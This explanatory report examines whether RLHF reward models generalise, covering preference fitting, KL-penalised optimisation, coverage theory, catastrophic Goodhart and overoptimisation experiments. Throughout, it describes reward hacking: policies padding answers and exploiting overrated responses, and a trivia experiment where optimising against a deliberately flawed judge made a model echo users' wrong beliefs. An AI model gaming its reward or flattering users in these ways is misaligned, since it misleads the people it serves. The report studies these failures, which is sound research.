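# Whether a reward model can generalise well enough to guide reinforcement learning from human feedback

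## How reward models are trained and what generalising would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models first learn to predict the next word of text from the internet, which makes them fluent but doesn't necessarily make their answers helpful or truthful. In RLHF, people compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and outputs its prediction as a score. The language model, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that score highly.

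Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a reward model because human judgement is expensive. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, put the need at hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone would pay people to watch. Their human raters gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model had to judge the rest alone. The purpose of a reward model is to judge behaviour that no person has looked at, and how reliably it can do so is a question about generalisation.

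### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) popularised the three-step recipe now in common use. It describes how OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step, supervised fine-tuning, produced a policy that already answered sensibly. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a set of preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with the preferred one labelled), 36 of them if there are nine answers, and the team fitted a reward model to these pairs. Finally, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer,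 and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy in small steps towards higher scores.

The reward model is a modified language model. Its builders replace the last layer, which normally turns the model's internal state into a choice of next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. They then need a way to connect that number to the labels, because people have only said which response they prefer and have not given scores.

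The connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

> P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. Then exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65. Since 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) is about 0.73, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

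Training uses this formula to fit the reward model to people's choices. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, which widens the gap between the two scores when people agree with the model's current ranking and narrows or reverses it when they disagree.

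Two properties of this procedure matter for everything that follows. One is that only differences count. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a slightly stronger version: the constant can be a different one for each prompt. A score of 1.5 therefore carries no meaning on its own. The better of two dreadful answers can earn it, and a 1.5 on one prompt is not comparable with a 1.5 on another. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.)

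The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, so no reward model could have predicted every label. Christiano and colleagues accounted for the noise in the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the right answer is.

### Training the policy against the score

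If the reward model were perfect, the policy could simply maximise its score. It is not perfect, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy maximises the average of

> r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave it. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The number β sets the price of moving.

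This problem has an exact solution, which Zhao derives. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. PPO only approximates this, but the formula shows how strongly the reward model's scores affect the result. Suppose the starting model gives equal probability to the two earlier answers, A and B, which scored 1.5 and 0.5. With β at 1, the optimal policy gives A about 2.7 times as often as B. With β at 0.1, it gives A about 22,000 times as often. That is fine if A really is better, but the policy would favour A just as strongly if the one-point gap were a mistake in the reward model.

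Researchers call the learned score the proxy reward. They check the result of training against a better standard, the gold reward, which usually comes from fresh human judgements or a stronger model standing in for them. Overoptimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward starts to fall. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in it. Ouyang and colleagues included the KL penalty to reduce overoptimisation. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to those for which there is some reason to trust the reward model's scores, but it doesn't correct errors in the scores.

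Another method, best-of-n sampling, uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Experimenters like this method because it is easy to set up and because they can control the amount of optimisation by changing n.

### Kinds of reward model

In most of the literature, "reward model" means a scalar reward model, which has a layer that outputs one number per answer. A generative reward model keeps its ability to write and judges in words. It may write a paragraph comparing the answers before it gives a verdict, or it may be asked whether an answer is good, with the probability of the word "Yes" serving as the reward. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds that generative reward models can use other language-model techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and document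 retrieval.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but the trained policy defines an implicit one. The exact solution above gives the best policy for a given reward, and it can be rearranged to give the reward for which a given policy is best. Up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared, this reward is β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). So if DPO has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B, the implied gap in reward is β times the logarithm of 4, or about 1.4β. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls scalar and implicit reward models "almost identical", which makes any difference in how they generalise interesting. DPO still has to generalise from a finite set of comparisons to answers outside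 it.

For some tasks, developers can do without a learned reward model. They can check a program with unit tests, or a sum against a known answer. These verifiable rewards have their own weaknesses, but they do not depend on a model of human taste. Developers still use learned reward models for the many tasks that have no automatic check, such as giving advice, explaining ideas, setting the right tone, and writing summaries or stories.

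### From video games to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues started the current line of work in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. Their raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. With 700 such comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to continuing text in a given style in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues applied it to writing summaries in 2020. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to respond to whatever customers typed. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI had made InstructGPT the default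 on its paid service by the time it published *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

The 2017 paper also reports an early failure of generalisation. Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, so that the reward model was trained on the agent's latest behaviour. When they collected comparisons only at the start, the agent playing Pong (a simple table-tennis game) sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to long, repetitive rallies. The reward model had captured part of what counts as playing well, and the agent had optimised that part. The team concluded that human feedback needs to continue during reinforcement learning.

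Language-model developers can do the same by collecting new comparisons on the current policy and refitting the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues describe this loop, but report that most of their comparisons came from the supervised policies and only some from policies trained with PPO. Much of the time, their reward model therefore scored answers from a different source than the ones it had learned from.

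### Four ways the data can change

That mismatch is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to limited feedback combined with a flexible model, which together lead to wrong rewards for inputs the model did not see in training. But a reward model might generalise to some kinds of unfamiliar input and not to others.

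The simplest change is a new prompt. Suppose the labelled comparisons came from requests for recipes, emails and short stories, and then a tenant asks in Polish how to get a deposit back from a landlord. The reward model must use what it learned from those comparisons to judge answers on a topic and in a language they barely covered. InstructGPT's data were more than 96% English, so this problem existed from the beginning.

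The answers can also change while the prompt stays the same. A hiring manager may notice that detailed cover letters tend to come from careful applicants, but the rule stops working once applicants learn of it and all send long letters. In Zhao's language-model example, raters prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model then learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy learns to pad. The labels were correct, but the correlation between length and quality held only among the answers people compared, not among those the policy later produced.

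Unlike the shifts most machine-learning systems face, this one is caused by training itself, which moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhao defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between the reward model's prediction error on the answers used to build the comparison data and its error on the optimised policy's answers. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call the same mismatch between earlier policies' answers and the current policy's answers "reward shift".

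A reward model may also have to generalise to people with different preferences. In an example from RMGAP, a benchmark for reward models, one person who asks what armed robbery is may want a precise legal definition, while another may want an explanation for a safety workshop with teenagers. The same answer would not suit both. If the prompt states what the person wants, a reward model can in principle adjust. Often the prompt does not, and the score then reflects the labellers' average preferences. Chaudhari and colleagues also note that the people who evaluate a finished system may not be the people whose judgements trained its reward model.

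Ouyang and colleagues ran a small test of this. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6% on the left-out group, against 72.4% on the groups in the training data. The small drop is encouraging, but the shift between groups was also small, because all these labellers had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions. In its announcement, OpenAI asked for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the system should do.

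Finally, the task can be harder than any of the labelled ones. A labeller who can check a ten-line program may have no idea whether a ten-thousand-line one is correct. A reward model trained on the short programs would have to apply the same standard of correctness to the long ones, but it might instead reward features that go with correctness in short programs, such as tidy formatting and confident comments. Collecting more labels is an obvious remedy for the other shifts, but it may fail here because the labellers would be guessing. Christiano and colleagues may have seen a mild case in the Atari game Qbert, where their system never beat the first level with human feedback. They suggested that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to judge.

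In real use, these changes occur together. For example, a new kind of user might ask a harder question on an unfamiliar topic, and a newly optimised policy might answer in a style that no labeller saw.

### Three versions of the question

People who ask whether reward models generalise may have any of three things in mind:

1. Does the reward model rank unfamiliar answers correctly?
2. Does it stay correct while a policy optimises against it?
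3. Is it right where people cannot check?

It is easy to slide from one to another, and much of the disagreement about reward models looks less puzzling once they are apart.

Ranking is the easiest to measure. Researchers take preference pairs that the reward model has not seen, ideally from a different source than its training data, and count how often it scores the preferred answer higher. The test set stays fixed, and every pair counts equally.

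Optimisation is a harsher test than comparing random pairs of answers, because it selects for answers that the reward model scores too high. Suppose a reward model ranks everything perfectly except for one odd type of answer, which it scores far too high, and that one in a thousand of the policy's answers is of this type. On random pairs, the reward model errs at most about 0.2% of the time, so it would look nearly flawless on a benchmark. But in best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, at least one odd answer appears in 63% of batches, and the reward model picks it every time it appears. A reward model can therefore be highly accurate on random pairs and still be useless for best-of-n.

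A reward model can also have low accuracy and still guide training well. It might misrank many pairs of answers that are almost equally good, yet a policy trained against it could improve steadily, because preferring a slightly worse answer does little harm. The effect of the errors on training depends on where they occur, how large they are, and whether the policy can learn to produce the answers affected.

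The third question concerns cases where nobody involved knows the right answer, whereas both of these tests assume that somebody does. If human judgement is the gold reward, a reward model that predicted human verdicts perfectly, on every answer and under any amount of optimisation, would do as well as possible on the first two tests. It would still score a confident, false answer above a hesitant, true one whenever people preferred the false one, and a policy trained against it would learn to give such answers. Passing the first two tests is therefore little evidence of passing the third. Passing the third doesn't guarantee passing the others either. A reward model could use knowledge from its original language training to recognise a correct proof that its labellers can't judge, and still give an email a higher score for padding.

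The questions also need different evidence. A good set of held-out comparisons is enough to test ranking. Testing optimisation requires training a policy, or at least running best-of-n, and comparing the proxy reward with a gold reward as optimisation pressure increases. Testing cases that humans cannot check requires a source of truth that the labellers did not have. Experimenters can get one, for example, by hiding known answers from the labellers or by using labellers less expert than the final judge.

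Researchers still consider the question open. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) proposed a training method to improve generalisation, but wrote that obtaining a reliable and generalisable reward model for unseen data "remains an open problem". In February 2026, Tang and colleagues called the theoretical understanding of RLHF's generalisability "premature". In May 2026, Zhou and Li's benchmark paper, *RMGAP*, described the generalisation of reward models as "largely unexplored", meaning generalisation across users who want different things from the same task. Benchmarks built around one universal preference cannot measure this. Researchers had already done a good deal of testing on unfamiliar prompts and answers, including in the 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues.

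## What theory says about rewards learned from limited comparisons

Even a little optimisation can steer a policy towards a rare type of answer that the reward model overrates, like the one in the earlier best-of-n example. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers are worthless but get the top score because of a flaw in the reward model. If the model ranks all other answers correctly, it is right on about 98% of random pairs, but best-of-100 still picks a worthless answer 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100).

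The KL divergence gives little warning. Line up the starting model's answers by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at position u by n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers gives

> KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100 this is about 3.6 nats, the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms. A policy that kept only one thirty-seventh of its former answers, in the same proportions, would move equally far. A policy that raised the share of flawed answers to 63% and changed nothing else would move only 2.3 nats.

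Training with a KL penalty has the same weakness. Suppose flawed answers make up 1% of the output before training and score one point above all the others. The best policy, by the exact solution given earlier, multiplies their share by exp(1/β) before rescaling. Their share rises to 2.7% when β is 1, which a developer might never notice, and to 99.6% when β is 0.1.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analysed nearly this case and then tried it on a real model. They had Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, answer 58 trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief about each. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and it gave the user's 3.1% of the time. The same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user, served as the judge. Optimising against this judge with β at 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%.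 The result confirms that moderate optimisation can make a rare mistake frequent, but it doesn't show how common such flaws in a judge are, because the team introduced this one on purpose.

The team then tried to repair the judge by drawing 256 answers from the original model and replacing the judge's scores for them with true labels. The error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, because 97% of the sampled answers were correct and the judge's mistake was overrating wrong ones. When the team instead sampled from a distribution that favoured answers an optimised policy might produce, the same number of labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

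### Where comparisons constrain the reward

Most theoretical guarantees for learned rewards require some form of coverage. A dataset covers a policy if it contains enough comparisons involving the kinds of answers the policy gives.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what this means for the Bradley-Terry model. They assume that the true reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of d numerical features of each answer. The features might be the internal state of a language model just before its last layer, in which case training the reward model means finding the weights. With n comparisons, the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), but only in the directions in which the compared answers differed. If both answers in every pair were equally polite, no number of pairs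 would reveal how much people value politeness.

This gap can lead a policy to choose badly. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with just four possible answers in which a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer earns at least 0.1 less reward on average than the best policy, however many comparisons there are. Suppose a dataset keeps growing but includes only one comparison involving answer C, against an answer A that is truly one point better. C wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, that win is the reward model's only evidence about C, and the model fits it best by scoring C as far above A as its parameters allow. The policy then picks C, and more comparisons among the other answers would not correct the mistake.

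Their remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each answer at the low end of what the data allow, so that an answer that won its only comparison by luck gets little credit. In the four-answer case, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a rough version of the same idea, because it keeps the policy near answers like those in the data. It is only a rough version because the penalty depends on how probable an answer was under the starting model, not on how many people compared answers like it.

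Comparisons cannot cover every possible text answer, but covering only the starting model's typical answers is too little, because the policy is supposed to improve on them. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) notes in its discussion of assumptions that if the comparisons contain only the work of weak policies, there is no guarantee that the reward model will recognise good work from a stronger policy.

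Between these extremes, a proof can use the KL penalty. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model, on the grounds that training won't leave that neighbourhood. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that partial coverage is enough for RLHF if the learned reward is bounded. Without a bound, an unseen answer could score high enough to dominate the policy's output, however strong the KL penalty. Developers often clip or normalise rewards, so this condition is reasonable. The paper also proves that offline methods such as DPO, which train on a fixed set of pairs and never sample from the current policy, lack this guarantee.

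Even a small neighbourhood in KL divergence, though, can contain policies that behave quite differently from the starting model. The best-of-100 policy is only 3.6 nats from its starting model, yet most of its answers are of a type that made up 1% of the original output. To cover that neighbourhood, the comparisons would have to include many of these rare answers.

### Two generalisation bounds from 2026

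Two papers from early 2026 try to bound how well RLHF as a whole generalises. They make different assumptions about the reward and leave different questions unanswered.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* that earlier analyses needed coverage conditions that high-dimensional data rarely meet and treated policy training as an exact calculation. Their own proof assumes a linear reward with bounded features and weights. It also assumes what they call feature coverage, which means that as the number of training prompts n grows, the features seen in training come to span nearly all the features that could matter, and the part left out shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

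Under these assumptions, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount of order n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of prompts. Quadrupling the number of prompts therefore halves the bound. The rate doesn't depend on the number of features, which matters because language models have thousands. The proof also covers partly optimised policies. For stochastic gradient ascent, which updates the policy on one prompt at a time, training for T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/8). T would have to grow as n⁴ for this term to shrink as fast as the sampling error. With InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, n⁴ is about 10^18 steps. Nobody trains for that long, so if RLHF works in practice, it must be for reasons that this part of the proof doesn't cover.

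A larger omission for this report is that Li and colleagues assume the true reward is available for every prompt and answer. In their bound, n is the number of prompts, not comparisons, and there is no term for a reward model's mistakes. The bound therefore covers only whether a policy trained on some prompts would do well on others if the reward were right. Their experiments are small simulations with 24 and 32 features, built to satisfy the assumptions.

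Tang and colleagues put the reward model's mistakes at the centre. They compare the score that a developer measures for a policy, which is its average learned reward minus an estimated KL penalty, with the score it would get under the true reward and the exact penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

> sampling error + C × √L + clipping error

Sampling error comes from testing the policy on finitely many prompts and answers. L is the reward model's mean squared error on data like its training data. C, the coverage coefficient, is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data. C is 1 if the policy still matches the distribution of the training data. Clipping error arises because developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled answers and cap extreme values to keep training stable.

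The best-of-100 example illustrates the middle term. Suppose the flawed answers have a learned reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and all other scores are exact. The mean squared error L is then 0.01, and its square root is 0.1. For best-of-100, C is about 7, so the learned reward can overstate the policy's quality by at most about 0.7. The actual overstatement is 0.63, which is close to the bound. If the policy gave only flawed answers, C would be 10, and both the bound and the overstatement would be 1.

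Sampling error is small compared with the 0.7. With 31,000 prompts and one answer to each, Tang and colleagues' formula gives a sampling error of about 0.017 at 95% confidence, before a multiplier that depends on the clipping. Testing on more prompts would reduce this error but not the 0.7.

A developer can't use the bound to certify that a model is safe, for three reasons. First, the proof assumes that C is finite but doesn't limit its size, and C can become very large for long answers. If the squared ratio averages 1.05 for each word, independently of the other words, C is about 200,000 over 500 words, and a bound of that size is useless for a reward between 0 and 1. Second, L is hard to know because it compares the learned reward with the true one, and labels only record which of two answers somebody preferred. Third, clipping changes the objective, so no amount of data removes that term.

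Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of one factor for new prompts and another for new answers. This helps developers diagnose whether a reward model is failing because users are sending unfamiliar requests or because the policy has drifted, and collect comparisons accordingly. Tang and colleagues don't work out how many comparisons that would take.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that fitting a reward model to the starting policy's answers gives an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, meaning that the estimate need not approach the right one as more of these answers are added. A model that cannot fit every answer well fits best where it has the most data, so the model that best fits the starting policy's answers may fit the updated policy's answers poorly.

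The proofs by Zhu and colleagues and Li and colleagues also fix the features in advance, whereas a neural reward model has to learn from the comparisons which features matter. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises such analyses for avoiding the problem of feature learning. If the model learns to reward length where people cared about completeness, a guarantee about the weights on the right features does not apply to it.

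### Low error does not guarantee low regret

Regret is the difference between the true reward of the best possible policy and that of the policy obtained. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model leads to low regret if its average error is small enough, but the error required depends on the data distribution. For any fixed level of average error, some distributions still allow high regret.

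If a fixed data distribution gives some probability to everything a policy might do, a low enough expected error on that distribution guarantees low regret. How low the error must be depends on the distribution. For any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model achieves that error and a policy optimised against it still has high regret. For this to happen, the data only need to contain very few examples of some bad behaviour.

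Suppose one answer in a million is of a type that the reward model overrates by ten points. This adds 0.00001 to the average error, too little for any test set to detect. A policy that maximised the reward would give only answers of that type. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty for moving away from a starting policy. In this example, if all other answers score the same, the overrated type makes up more than half of the policy's output once the penalty's weight, β, falls below about 0.7.

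These results show what can happen, but they don't imply that training tends to produce reward models with such errors, or that a policy would find a one-in-a-million answer in the time available. PPO learns from the answers it samples, and it may never sample one that rare. The proofs do refute the common argument that a reward model must be safe to optimise because it scored well on held-out data. That conclusion needs a further premise about where the remaining errors lie or how far the policy can search.

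### When a KL penalty fails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty is enough to make optimisation improve quality. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The answer depends on how quickly the probability of very large errors falls as their size increases.

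A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. If a learned reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, one answer in a million scores above 100. Raising the share of those answers to 1% adds more than a point to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Answers that score above 10,000 start out at one in a trillion. Raising their share to one in 10,000 also adds more than a point, but the KL divergence is only 0.002 nats. By favouring answers even further into the tail, a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence.

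The trick doesn't work with light tails. If the probability of exceeding x were e^(−x), the same two steps would take about 0.94 and 1.0 nats. The answers needed are so improbable that the number of nats required to favour them is never small.

Kwa and colleagues consider language models in general, with a reward that depends only on the finished text. They prove that if true quality is light-tailed and errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high learned reward and close to zero KL divergence from the starting model, but a true quality no better than the starting model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, and it doesn't require the errors to be related to quality in any particular way.

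Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result under stricter conditions. If errors and quality are both light-tailed, the errors are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit. This can fail if the errors are not independent of quality. In one example they give, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only middling answers have noisy scores. The highest scores then go to middling answers whose errors happened to be large and positive, so strong selection returns those instead of the outstanding ones.

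The best-of-100 example also violates independence, because the errors all fall on worthless answers. The policy fails even though the rewards are bounded and so have no heavy tail. A developer who has ruled out heavy tails has therefore ruled out one way for the KL penalty to fail, but still faces the most ordinary one, in which the errors depend on how good the answer is.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, produce heavy-tailed rewards. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments), and used the larger one to score 16,000 chatbot-written texts as well. The rewards mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best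 one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats, for a gain of about 0.02 points.

This is only mildly encouraging, because a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and only two small models were tested. Kwa and colleagues also stress that they show only that catastrophic policies exist, and that training may well find other policies instead. They think reward and KL divergence are more likely to rise together, which could leave room for real improvement. They are less hopeful about runs in which the developer holds the KL divergence at a fixed target.

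Kwa and colleagues' light-tailed finding does not explain why true quality falls in experiments with simulated judges when optimisation goes too far. They suggest that errors and quality are not independent, because whatever raises a score by mistake also tends to make the answer worse. Padding would be an example. If they are right, the useful thing to measure is whether a reward model's errors coincide with bad answers, rather than how large the errors are.

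### Whether there is a single reward to learn

All of these results assume that a true reward exists and that the comparisons are noisy evidence of it. But people disagree, and the data usually don't record who made each comparison or why. Zhao notes that a majority label can hide serious harm to a minority.

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, while the other 40% find A offensive. The labels favour A 60% of the time, however strongly the minority objects. They would look the same if everybody mildly preferred A and sometimes misclicked. In both cases, the Bradley-Terry model puts A about 0.4 points above B. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy then gives A 98% of the time.

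In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for missing information such as the labeller's identity or whether the labeller was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They prove that ordinary preference learning combines hidden contexts according to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it wins against the alternatives.

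The Borda count can rank one answer first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, for an average of 60%. B beats A in only 40% but always beats C, for an average of 70%. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs will therefore score B highest, although most labellers prefer A. Without C in the dataset, the model would score A highest. So when people disagree, the choice of which answers to compare affects both what the reward model is trained to learn and how accurately it learns it.

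*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could solve within the same framework, and fundamental ones, which developers would have to avoid or make up for by other means. It classes reward model misgeneralisation as tractable. The fundamental problems it lists include the hacking of imperfect rewards and the impossibility of representing a diverse society with a single reward function.

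The coverage results fit the first judgement well, since comparisons in the right places do help. The second is harder to assess, because the theorems show that some reward hacking is always possible while any error remains, but not how much a realistic amount of training would produce.

An obvious reply to the third is to give the reward model the missing context. A reward can depend on the user as well as on the prompt and answer. In the three-answer example, a reward model that takes the user's group as an input can rank A first for one group and B first for the other, which removes the contradiction. This is still one function, with one more input. When a person states what they want in the prompt, the prompt already supplies this input.

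This reply seems right for many disagreements. People who want short answers and people who want long ones need not share a reward. But adding a description of the user as an input makes the generalisation problem larger. A few dozen contractors supplied InstructGPT's comparisons, and nearly all its users had labelled nothing. In Tang and colleagues' terms, the description becomes part of the prompt, so an unfamiliar kind of user is a shift in the distribution of prompts. If a group supplies 1% of the labelled prompts but 20% of the requests in use, the coverage factor for prompts is about 2.2, which might be tolerable. If the group supplied none, the factor is infinite and there is no guarantee.

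The context also has to be known, but requests often leave it out, as in RMGAP's armed-robbery example. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Their reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide spread is a sign that the score depends on missing information. A cautious policy can then avoid answers that some people would hate, although it still lacks information about which people it is talking to.

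Even with the right context, a reward model has to use it selectively. It should adjust an answer's score for a user's taste in style, but not for a user's mistaken belief about a fact. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' trivia experiment, the judge conditioned its reward on the user's beliefs, and optimising against that reward made the model give wrong answers far more often. Users' own comparisons may not separate taste from mistaken belief, because people can prefer an answer for agreeing with them.

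Conditioning the reward on the user also doesn't help when the answer affects somebody else. If a man asks for help finding where his former partner lives, a reward fitted to his preferences will favour an answer that she has good reason to object to. The developer has to decide whose judgement counts, however many comparisons they collect.

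## Experiments that optimise against a simulated human judge

Theory shows that optimising a learned reward can go wrong, but not how soon this happens with an actual reward model. Measuring this with human judges is too expensive because detecting small differences in quality takes many labels, so most experiments replace the judges with a model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design that later experiments followed. It used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated human, called the gold model. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy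 against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the answers' gold scores throughout.

The proxies were smaller than the gold model, usually by a wide margin. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same design to test groups of reward models, explains that this difference in size imitates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

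An example from Gao and colleagues' appendix shows what the measurements look like up close. The prompt is a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy has 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 returns "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returns a sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scores at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. At best-of-30,000 the answer is a pothole, and the gold score is back up to 0.55. Single prompts are this erratic, but the average over many prompts rises smoothly and then falls. (The gold model also prefers the pothole to the sponge, which is worth remembering when its scores stand in for human judgement.)

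### The 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They used the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. After setting the starting policy's average score to zero, they fitted

> best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)
>
> reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, R/d is the average gain per unit of d. For best-of-n, this average starts at α and drops by β with each unit of d. For reinforcement learning, it equals α at d = 1 and drops by β each time d grows by a factor of about 2.7. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right when d is very close to zero, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

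The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. By the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, this corresponds to an n of about 1,400.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
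| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten samples, and the gold score declines slowly after its peak as n increases. It wouldn't return to zero until n reached about 200 billion.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d. With α = 0.75 and β = 0.3, also invented, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gold score is 1.34. At twice that d, the score has fallen to 0.83. The peak is sensitive to small changes in β. Reducing β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak to d = 7.4 and raises the gold score there to 1.85.

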